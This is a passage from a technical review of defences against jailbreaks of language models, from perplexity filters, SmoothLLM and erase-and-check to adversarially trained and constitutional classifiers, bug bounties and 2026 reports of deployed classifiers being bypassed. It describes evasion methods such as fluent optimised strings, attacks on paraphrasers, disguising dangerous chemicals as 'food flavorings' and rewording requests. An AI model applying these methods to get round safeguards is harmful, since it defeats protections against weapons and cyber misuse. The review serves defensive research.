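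They did not publish a false positive rate for this classifier. Their accuracy scores, which combine missed attacks with false alarms, are consistent with about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts. These prompts came from the same seven collections as the training data, so the classifier would probably make more mistakes on real traffic.

Even a low false positive rate affects many people when a service is large. At 0.5%, a filter flags 5,000 of a million harmless requests. If the same traffic contained 100 attacks and the filter caught them all, only about one flagged request in 51 would be an attack. At the 6.3% average for whole prompts, it would flag 63,000 of the million harmless requests.

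The errors would also fall mainly on particular users. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexities in short messages containing program code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or words from languages other than English. GPT-2 learned mostly from English web pages, so speakers of rarer languages could trigger a GPT-2 filter by writing normally. A typing error can also greatly raise the perplexity of a short text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2's perplexity as 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd", which is above the threshold of about 1,000 that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas's simple filter.

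Some of these errors depend on the scoring model. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different language models are not comparable, so an operator who changes the scoring model has to set a new threshold. *LatentBreak* (2025) notes that scores rise more clearly at an adversarial string in some models than in others. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a method that judges individual tokens by their probabilities and context, so the operator doesn't have to choose a window size.

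### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

Instead of rejecting a suspicious prompt, an operator can have a second language model rewrite it. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the request but drops the string, which has no meaning to preserve. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase GCG prompts for three open models:

| Model | Attack, no defence | Attack, paraphrased | Request without a string |
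|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the adversarial string's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It could do little for Alpaca, which answered almost every harmful request even without an attack. GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request, which added another check.

Paraphrasing also changes harmless requests. The models' AlpacaEval scores fell by roughly 10% to 15%, partly because GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewriting it. An operator could limit this loss by paraphrasing only the prompts that a perplexity filter flags.

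Retokenisation is a milder change that leaves the text intact but splits it into different tokens. Many tokenisers start from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge common adjacent pairs, so "studying" might become one token. Randomly skipping some merges might produce "study" and "ing" instead. Chat models can usually still understand such text, but an optimised string may depend on its exact tokens to work.

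When Jain and colleagues skipped 40% of the tokeniser's merges, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon. Retokenisation therefore weakened the attack much less than paraphrasing did. Vicuna also answered 11% of harmful requests that had no adversarial string, up from 6%, possibly because its safety training had used normally tokenised text.

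### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes random changes to several copies of a prompt and combines the results by voting. It can replace scattered characters, replace a block of neighbouring characters, or insert new ones. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt because the operator doesn't know where the adversarial string is, or whether there is one.

If Q_1 to Q_N are the altered copies, and JB(Q) is 1 when the main model's reply to Q is a jailbreak and 0 when it isn't, the vote is

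V = 1 if [JB(Q_1) + … + JB(Q_N)] / N > γ, and V = 0 otherwise

The threshold γ is usually one half. The system then returns one of the replies that match the result of the vote. For example, if seven of ten copies lead to refusals, the user receives a refusal.

To calculate how often this works, Robey and colleagues assumed that a string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever at least k characters of the string change, and succeeds otherwise. Let a be the probability that a randomly altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. With γ at one half, the defence succeeds when at least half the copies fail:

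P(defence succeeds) = sum over t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N of C(N, t) × a^t × (1 − a)^(N−t)

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N. If a = 0.8, the probability is 80% with one copy, 94% with five and 99% with eleven. If a = 0.4, it falls from 40% with one copy to 32% with five. Voting helps only if each altered copy is more likely than not to stop the attack.

The value of a depends on how many changes fall within the string. The Llama-2 prompts in the study averaged 168 characters, including 95 in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix, so an attack that fails after five changes would fail on nearly every copy. A 20-character noise prefix would have only about two characters changed.

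SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2 to below 1% in tests with more than six copies and scattered replacements. With only two copies, the rates fell to 13.9% and 3.1%. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR's readable jailbreaks, roughly halving their success on Vicuna and GPT-4.

The assumption behind the calculation is too strict. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how GCG's success on Llama-2 changed as they replaced more characters in the suffix, and fitted the curve

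ASR(k) ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

After six changes, the attack still succeeds about 4.4% of the time, and the curve never falls below 1.3%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assumed only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes. This gives a lower bound on a:

a ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k changes fall within the string)

The bound is more realistic, but an operator has to estimate ε from existing attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the random changes. A search that favoured strings that still work after such changes could produce a higher ε, and the calculated protection would no longer apply.

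Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against an adaptive attack. SmoothLLM's random character changes block gradients, so they ran GCG on a substitute that averages over altered tokens, then used the resulting strings against SmoothLLM. These strings worked no better than ordinary GCG strings. The result depends on how closely the substitute matches SmoothLLM, so it is weak evidence that other adaptive attacks would fail.

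SmoothLLM also makes answers worse, because the main model answers altered text. Vicuna's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77.4% to 71.9% with 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed. Larger changes led the model to respond that the question contained unrelated words, which some judges count as a jailbreak. An operator could reduce these problems by applying the vote to a classifier's verdicts and sending the original prompt to the main model.

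Other smoothing methods have mathematical guarantees that cover only certain changes to the input. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates average guarantees of 6.4 and 6.6 token substitutions for two of them. These guarantees apply within a region of fixed size and do not cover an added string of arbitrary length.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a defence with a guarantee against added strings. It runs a safety classifier on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and flags the prompt if the classifier flags any of them. To protect against suffixes of up to d tokens, it removes one token from the end, then two, up to d.

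To prove the guarantee, let P be a harmful request that the classifier flags, and let s be a suffix of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions of P + s is P, so the procedure flags P + s. This holds for any suffix within the length limit, including those found by future search methods. Removing tokens from the start gives the same guarantee for prefixes.

The guarantee depends on the classifier flagging P. Kumar and colleagues measured how often classifiers flagged harmful requests from AdvBench when there was no attack. Llama 2, instructed to act as a classifier, flagged 92% of them. They also trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for the task, and it flagged all 120 test requests. Its training requests also came from AdvBench, so this result may not carry over to other harmful requests. An attacker can also reword the request until the classifier no longer flags it, and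 the guarantee does not apply to the new wording.

The cost depends on where the string might be. For a 60-token prompt and a limit of 20 added tokens, the numbers are:

| Possible position of the string | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| After the request | 21 |
| Before or after the request | 41 |
| Before and after, up to 20 tokens on each side | 441 |
| One block anywhere | 1,011 |
| Separate tokens anywhere | about 8 × 10^15 |

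With DistilBERT on an A100, checking a prompt for one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in it took 0.3 seconds, while checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens, but SlotGCG has since scattered 20, which would be impractical to protect against in this way.

More checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If each check independently had a 0.5% false positive rate, 21 checks would flag 10% of harmless prompts, and 1,011 checks would flag 99%. Shortening a prompt can also change its meaning. For example, removing the end of "How do I shoot my sister's wedding?" can leave a question about shooting a person. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT to accept shortened harmless prompts, and it wrongly flagged only about 2% of harmless prompts when checking for suffixes or single blocks. They tested this on just 120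 harmless prompts, all written by ChatGPT.

They also used GCG directly against the DistilBERT classifier. Without erase-and-check, 12 added tokens were enough to reduce its detection rate to zero. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions restored detection to over 90%, in less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. Another variant repeatedly removes the token whose removal most increases the harmful score. After nine steps, it detected over 94% of the attacks and wrongly flagged less than 4% of harmless prompts. Neither variant has the original guarantee. The search targeted only the classifier, so the results don't show how well the variants withstand an adaptive attack.

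### Noise in the token embeddings

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, use the main model's refusals to detect jailbreaks. They argue that a successful jailbreak is a rare exception among many similar prompts that the model would refuse, so a small change is likely to bring the refusal back. The model would not normally refuse prompts similar to a harmless request, so a small change to one should not trigger a refusal.

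The detector adds noise to the embedding of one token, usually the last, and flags the prompt if the model now refuses. Otherwise, it tries again with different noise, up to a set number of attempts. Embeddings allow finer adjustments than characters or words, but too much noise makes the model produce gibberish.

Lin and colleagues found that successful noise often moved the embedding towards one of a few "anchor" tokens, which differ between model families. The search therefore tries steps towards these anchors first, then noise of random strength. Fifty attempts were enough to detect about 90% of jailbreaks. On Vicuna-13B, when the search found a refusal, it took an average of 10.5 attempts. But the search ends early only when the model refuses, so a harmless prompt normally uses every attempt, and most of the computing goes to ordinary users' requests.

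The detector caught 99% to 100% of GCG prompts on three open models and wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless instructions. Lin and colleagues also compared it with other defences on the same attacks. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna-13B, along with AlpacaEval scores for harmless instructions. The random search starts from a long handwritten prompt, while AutoDAN-Turbo writes readable jailbreaks and reuses strategies that have worked.

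| Defence | GCG | Random search | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 89% | 69% | 75% | 61.5 |
| Perplexity filter | 3% | 88% | 69% | 75% | 61.5 |
| Erase-and-check | 17% | 24% | 6% | 37% | 49.0 |
| SmoothLLM | 4% | 68% | 55% | 52% | 27.8 |
| Embedding noise | 1% | 11% | 0% | 26% | 61.2 |

The perplexity filter stopped nearly all GCG attacks but almost none of the random search attacks, although both use meaningless strings. The long handwritten prompt in the random search attacks probably diluted the string's high perplexity, as in the invented example, and a windowed filter might have done better. Erase-and-check and SmoothLLM reduced the quality of harmless answers much more here than in the papers that introduced them, so the loss of quality depends heavily on the settings and the type of request.

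Lin and colleagues also adapted PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, which both produce readable text, to attack the defended models. Against their detector on Vicuna, success rose from 0% to 2% for PAIR and from 26% to 33% for AutoDAN-Turbo. They did not report adapting GCG to search for strings that withstand the noise, which would test the defence against optimised strings more directly.

### Fluent strings and attacks that include the defence

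An attacker who knows about a perplexity filter can optimise for low perplexity as well as the target text, using the same kind of weighted loss that Zhang and colleagues used against detectors. Jain and colleagues gave low perplexity a weight of w and the target text a weight of 1 − w. At w = 0.1, the strings almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. As w increased further, the attack soon became less effective than the plain harmful request, and GCG could not find strings that were both fluent and effective.

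Shortening the string helped the attacker somewhat. At w = 0.1, ten-token strings succeeded on 52% of requests and passed the ten-token windowed filter 32% of the time. For 20-token strings, the rates were 32% and 17%. If passing the filter and jailbreaking the model were independent, about 17% of the ten-token strings would have done both.

Jain and colleagues warned that better text optimisers could change this result. Kumar and colleagues point to two methods from 2023, both called AutoDAN, that get past perplexity filters by producing natural-looking text. Likewise, in Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter worked very well against unreadable strings but poorly against readable attacks.

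In some settings, the attack text is more fluent than ordinary text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studied attackers who plant documents in a collection to make a system that searches it give worse answers. On one set of questions, perplexity barely separated the planted documents from genuine ones. On a set of financial texts, the planted documents had lower perplexity on average, and a filter for improbable text would have missed them all.

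Attackers can also include a paraphraser in the search. Jain and colleagues first found a string that worked on the main model, then optimised a prompt to make the paraphraser return that string. In one test, Llama-2-7B-Chat, acting as the paraphraser, returned all ten tokens of the string. The attack is harder without access to the paraphraser's weights, and Jain and colleagues left open whether it transfers to an unknown paraphraser.

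### Tests on fixed attack sets

A defence can look strong if its developers test it only on attack strings optimised before it existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, using fixed collections of attacks or general search methods with little computing power. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

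The attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning that rewarded a language model for writing successful attacks, searches in which a language model suggested changes, and a contest with more than 500 people. Four of the defences were separate detectors that checked the input for attacks. With access to each detector's confidence scores, the language-model search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful prompts looked like ordinary instructions, and the detectors would have had to flag much more harmless text to catch them.

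The 12 defences did not include perplexity filters, paraphrasing, SmoothLLM or erase-and-check, so these success rates do not apply to them directly. But much of the evidence for these methods has the same problem, because it comes from GCG suffixes tuned on undefended models. The problem also affects classifiers trained on known optimised strings.

Each method would need a different adaptive test. For SmoothLLM, the search could average the loss over many random changes and keep strings that still work after most of them. For the embedding detector, the search could penalise refusals under noise. Erase-and-check's guarantee covers every string up to the length limit, so the attacker would have to use longer strings or rewrite the request itself. Nasr and colleagues stress that even a strong test cannot prove a defence is secure by failing to break it. On a selected set of cases, their automated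 search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants together succeeded every time.

### The attacker's cost

Researchers disagree about whether increasing the computation an attack needs should count as a defence. Jain and colleagues argue that it should, because GCG needs far more computation than attacks on images, many attackers have limited budgets, and companies keep their classifiers' weights secret. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* similarly treats a perplexity limit as a constraint on the attacker, alongside available computation. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computation, and do not consider a defence secure if a group of GPUs can break it in a day.

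Newer chips and code have cut a GCG search from hours to minutes, which supports the second view. An attacker can also reuse a universal string, while a defence has to process every request, including harmless ones.

SmoothLLM illustrates this imbalance. Ten copies of a prompt take ten model runs, while a standard GCG search takes 256,000, so protecting a single prompt takes far less computation than attacking it. But over a million requests, the nine extra copies of each add nine million runs, about the same as 35 GCG searches. Counting runs also understates SmoothLLM's computation relative to GCG's, because SmoothLLM generates replies, while GCG only computes the probabilities of a short target.

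A perplexity filter needs much less computation. If the main model does the scoring, it already computes the necessary probabilities when it processes the prompt, as Google's report notes. The filter can stop people from reusing published GCG strings and force other attackers to search for fluent text, which is harder to find. Nasr and colleagues likewise consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, as part of a wider defence.

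## Training classifiers to withstand optimised strings

Besides using filters and random changes, which leave the classifier's weights unchanged, a developer can train the classifier so that fewer optimised strings work on it. The most direct way is to run the attacker's search during training, but this takes so much computation that researchers have tried substitutes, including random noise, shortened searches and large collections of machine-written attacks.

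### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights to lower its average loss on labelled texts. Adversarial training lowers the loss that remains after an attacker has added the most damaging string to each text. Let θ be the weights, x a text, y its correct label, and S the set of strings the attacker may add, such as all strings of up to 20 tokens. The aim is to find

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over s in S of L(θ; s + x, y) ]

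Here L is the loss for the correct label, which the attacker wants to raise. Suppose a classifier gives a harmful request a 95% probability of being unsafe. The loss is 0.05, so ordinary training on this request would hardly change the weights. If the worst string cuts the probability to 20%, the loss rises to 1.61, and adversarial training would change the weights much more.

In practice, developers repeatedly search for inputs that fool the current model, then train the model on those inputs with the correct labels. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this the basic defence against jailbreaks but warns that it is "not a silver bullet". One reason is that a search finds only some of the strings that work. The others may cause a much higher loss, so a low loss in training does not prove that the classifier is robust.

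The formula also assumes that the label stays correct whatever the attacker adds. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* points out that 20 freely chosen tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one. Training on such a string with the label "unsafe" would teach the classifier to flag harmless text.

The search is also slow. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues report in *HarmBench* (2024) that GCG takes 20 minutes to produce one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model, using one A100. Generating one string for each of 10,000 training texts would take about 3,300 GPU-hours, and the strings would become outdated as the weights changed.

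These figures are for attacks on a main model, but many classifiers are much smaller. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the main model. If search time fell in proportion, a string would take 11 seconds and the whole set about 31 GPU-hours. Computing time is therefore a weaker objection to adversarial training for a small classifier than for a main model.

### Random strings in place of optimised ones

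In *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models*, Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2023) used random strings to produce training data because they thought GCG required too much computation. They trained a DistilBERT classifier, the Adversarial Prompt Shield, on several collections of safe and unsafe dialogue, and added copies of the texts with noise at the end. One version used ten random words. The other two used ten or twenty items, each equally likely to be a word or a punctuation mark. The copies kept their original labels, so the classifier had to learn to ignore the noise.

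Even unoptimised noise caused serious errors in classifiers without this training. Ten random words reduced the average F1 score of BAD, an open classifier built by Facebook's AI researchers, from 0.72 to 0.40. A version of the Shield trained without noise fell from 0.77 to 0.53, while the version trained on random words fell only from 0.75 to 0.74.

Kim and colleagues then ran GCG on three open chatbots, using each classifier to screen the prompts. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier let the prompt through and the chatbot's reply contained no refusal phrase.

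| Classifier | Vicuna-7B | Falcon-7B | Guanaco-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 88.7% | 61.3% |
| BAD | 83.7% | 75.6% | 54.8% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 84.6% | 82.9% | 57.3% |
| Shield, no noise in training | 67.0% | 51.7% | 43.5% |
| Shield, ten random words | 61.3% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| Shield, ten words and punctuation marks | 48.5% | 38.5% | 26.3% |
| Shield, twenty words and punctuation marks | 40.0% | 28.0% | 24.8% |

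Part of the improvement came from better examples of harmful requests, since the Shield beat the older classifiers even without noise in training. Training with noise added a further 27 percentage points on Vicuna. The noise that looked most like a GCG suffix worked best, probably because the suffixes had 20 tokens and usually contained punctuation. Strings of a different length or style might get past the classifier more often.

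The training also made the classifier miss more plain requests. On AdvBench requests without any string, the F1 score was 0.92 for the version trained without noise and 0.80 for the version trained on twenty items. Every request in that set is harmful, so these scores mean the share flagged fell from about 86% to 66%. With Falcon as the chatbot, the success rate of plain requests rose from 9.6% to 22.0%.

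Many of the remaining failures may have little to do with the suffixes. On Falcon, the classifier trained on twenty items let through about 32% of the GCG prompts and about 36% of the plain requests that would otherwise have succeeded. On Vicuna, it let through 44% of such GCG prompts.

However, the searches targeted the chatbots, so the results show how well the classifier reads a request despite noise tuned on other models, not how well it would withstand strings tuned on the classifier itself. Kumar and colleagues' DistilBERT classifier, which was not trained on such noise, failed completely when GCG targeted it directly.

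### A main model trained against GCG

Mazeika and colleagues put GCG inside the training loop, but for a main model rather than a classifier. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 attack strings so that it doesn't have to start each search from scratch. At each training step, it picks eight of them, improves each with five steps of GCG against the current model, and trains on the results. It regularly replaces a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

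The training loss has three parts. If p(target) is the probability of the reply the attacker wants and p(refusal) the probability of a fixed refusal, the first two are

−log(1 − p(target)) and −log p(refusal)

The first loss term penalises the model for making the attacker's target likely, and the second rewards refusing. The third is the ordinary loss on harmless conversations, which helps the model stay useful. Training took 500 steps and 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Running a full 20-minute search for each of the 4,000 string updates would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

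GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the resulting model, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model scored 6.0 on a test of general conversation, while a comparable model without this training scored 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues found smaller gains against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP, and suggested training on several kinds of attack.

Andriushchenko and colleagues then found a prompt that succeeded against R2D2 on 90% of requests by itself. It contained an example of a harmful reply for the model to imitate. Adding their random search raised the success rate to 100%. The two teams used different requests and judges, but that probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the one between 5.9% and 90%. R2D2 had become resistant to one search with one kind of target, and its training had not covered prompts like the new one.

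Adversarial training can also make a search take more compute without stopping it. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reduces the task to its simplest form, where the only forbidden output is the word "purple". GCG still found working strings for adversarially trained models, but some needed 100 to 300 tokens and up to 3,000 steps. Across all the models, finding a string took 12 GPU-hours on average.

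An attacker always wants the same verdict from a classifier, so they can't get around its training by choosing a new target text, as they could with R2D2. The set of possible inputs is just as large, though, and a classifier trained only on noise could still fail on a rewritten request.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's researchers had also found that training a main model on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues instead trained separate classifiers on as wide a range of attacks as they could generate. This method relies on variety to make new attacks resemble something in the training data, rather than searching for the worst string for each text.

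The process starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language on permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes requests and replies for each category. Software then translates and paraphrases them, inserts them into known jailbreaks and combines these changes. Another model generates new attacks from descriptions of jailbreak techniques. The researchers add a large set of harmless requests to limit false positives. To cover a new danger, they can change the rules and generate new data.

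In tests with parts of this data left out, the classifiers generally caught more attacks as the amount of data and the number of such changes grew. Larger classifiers also did better.

The system uses both an input classifier and an output classifier. Because the output classifier can halt a reply at any token, the highest score so far decides what the user sees. Training only on that maximum can be unstable because it adjusts the weights for one token per reply. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained on a mixture:

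(1 − ω) × current probability of harm + ω × highest probability so far

They raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

The output classifier makes optimised strings less useful because it screens only the reply, which rarely contains the string. Sharma and colleagues list GCG among the attacks that output screening mitigates, citing earlier work.

### What the red-teamers tested

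To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to a bug bounty programme, and about 183 actively took part. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

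None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unrestricted model's to count. When answers had to match that model's detail, no report contained more than five. The prototype that produced these results refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for normal use.

The researchers then built a more practical version to block chemical weapons content, using smaller classifiers, more examples of harmless content and new thresholds. In automated tests, it reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computation rose by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, not on this version.

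Most of the red-teamers' techniques relied on readable text, such as role-play, conversations that gradually became more harmful, and questions split into innocent-looking parts. Some red-teamers also used encodings or put text in images. In the best reports, they mostly reworded a question until it seemed harmless, or prompted very long answers that scored well because of their length. They knew how the system was built but could not run GCG on the classifiers because they did not have the weights.

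The result is therefore good evidence that people found universal jailbreaks hard to write by hand, but much weaker evidence about optimised strings. An attacker might still transfer a string from an open classifier or use the system's responses to guide a search.

A noise prefix would target the input classifier, which stopped most of the otherwise successful attacks in one measurement. On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, 14% succeeded against a main model with trained refusals but no classifiers. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. If a string disabled the input classifier, the output classifier would have to catch many more attacks by itself.

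### A cheap check first, then a stronger classifier

Further tests exposed weaknesses in judging requests and replies separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how some attackers scattered a harmful question through a computer program and had the main model reassemble it. Others had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the reply looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request. Such disguises made the model less capable. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%.

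Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. This made it harder for attackers to find disguises that worked, but it needed 50% more computation. The researchers then added a small classifier that checks all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because it does not refuse anything itself.

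The final system's first stage is a linear probe, which needs even less computation because it reuses internal values that the main model already computes for each token. The probe multiplies these values by trained weights and adds the results to get a harm score. For an open 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would take about 8 billion.

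During training, the probe averages its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token does not cause a false alarm. The training labels cover whole exchanges, many of which begin harmlessly, so the loss gives more weight to tokens with high harm scores. Otherwise, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings because some of them led to harmful replies.

If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores:

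final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In an invented example, the probe gives 2.0 and the classifier 3.0, so the final score is 2.45. A noise prefix tuned on the classifier alone lowers its score to −2.0. The final score drops to 0.2, and a system with a threshold of 0 still blocks the exchange. To get past the system, the attacker has to lower the classifier's score further or lower the probe's score as well.

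Lowering only the probe's score could also be enough, because the larger classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe flags. Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. This is less certain when the attacker has the weights. Zhang and colleagues evaded a detector that reads internal values almost every time by including it in GCG's loss, and *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses a similar adaptation of GCG against another such detector. Anthropic keeps the weights of both the probe and the main model secret, which prevents a direct version of this attack.

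### Measured costs and robustness

Cunningham and colleagues tested each system with a bug bounty. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computation, relative to separate classifiers | Vulnerabilities found | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
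| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and well supported. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The company describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but its baseline is the 0.38% rate from 2025. The drop is about a third when compared with the separate classifiers in the table, and two of the other systems had slightly lower refusal rates.

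The evidence on robustness is weaker because the red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. If each query had an equal and independent chance of revealing a vulnerability, and the final system were no more robust than the one in the row above it, testers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about half the time. If the final system were only as robust as the separate classifiers, this would happen about 12% of the time. The 1,736 hours of testing therefore suggest an improvement over the oldest system but are not enough to distinguish the final system from the version with two classifiers.

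Nobody in the bug bounty found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some for the version without a probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. This is the most relevant result for optimised strings, although the paper does not describe the tools. It shows that a system can withstand hundreds of thousands of queries from bounty hunters and still fail against a more systematic search. The UK AI Security Institute has since broken deployed classifiers with an automated attack.

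### Deployed classifiers in 2026

Anthropic considered Claude Fable 5 too dangerous to release without classifiers. When it launched the model in June 2026, it sent requests that the classifiers flagged in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Blocking distillation, which means training one model on another's replies, could also make it harder to build a substitute model for finding strings that transfer.

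Sending a flagged request to a weaker model makes a false positive less harmful, because the user still gets an answer, so a developer can set a lower threshold for flagging. The safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. But the system tells users when it switches models, so an attacker learns whether the classifier flagged each request and could use that to guide a search.

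Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing before the launch had produced no universal jailbreak. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The government was concerned about a possible way around the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, the law firm Greenberg Traurig reported.

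Anthropic called the technique a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had shown the government's report to the security expert Katie Moussouris. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, quotes her as saying that Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues but agreed to "fix this code", and that the testers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considered this normal defensive work, not a bypass.

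On these accounts, the testers reworded the request without using an optimised string, and the dispute was about whether the classifier should have blocked the new version. Better resistance to noise would not settle that question, because the same repair can help a defender or reveal a weakness to an attacker. A working noise prefix could be more serious, since one string might get many kinds of request past the classifier.

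By 1 July, Anthropic and the government had resolved the dispute, and the company announced new safeguards and called for a shared standard for judging how severe a jailbreak is (Anthropic, 2026). In a separate post, it proposed such a framework and invited researchers to report cybersecurity jailbreaks for Fable 5 through a new bug bounty programme. The company does not expect classifiers to stop every attack. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that Anthropic considers perfect resistance probably impossible for any current model, so it also monitors use and keeps customer data for 30 days to detect misuse.

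Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an essay published on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the pause will last until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had continued to update Fable and Mythos in the months before the essay.

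## Detecting the search across many requests

A GCG run tests hundreds of thousands of strings. An attacker who has the classifier's weights runs those tests on their own hardware, where the operator can't see them. Without the weights, the attacker has to send each test to the operator's service. If the service returns only "blocked" or "passed", each answer provides at most one bit, and usually much less because nearly all early attempts get the same result. The search therefore takes many requests, and many of them have to be similar because the attacker can tell whether a small change helped only by comparing texts that are otherwise alike.

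One request from such a search gives the operator little evidence. A flagged request looks like any other blocked request with some odd text attached, and nothing marks a request that passes as suspicious. The operator can see the pattern only by looking at many requests together. Researchers call a defence "stateful" if it keeps a record of earlier requests, and "stateless" if it judges each one alone.

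### The UK AI Security Institute's recommendation

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated black-box search had found universal prefixes against two deployed classifier systems. The search took about 660,000 queries (about $330) against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and 800,000 (about $210) against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, so the price of queries would deter few attackers.

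The accompanying paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), reports results for the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025 and GPT-5 on 6 and 7 November 2025. These results are not evidence about later versions.

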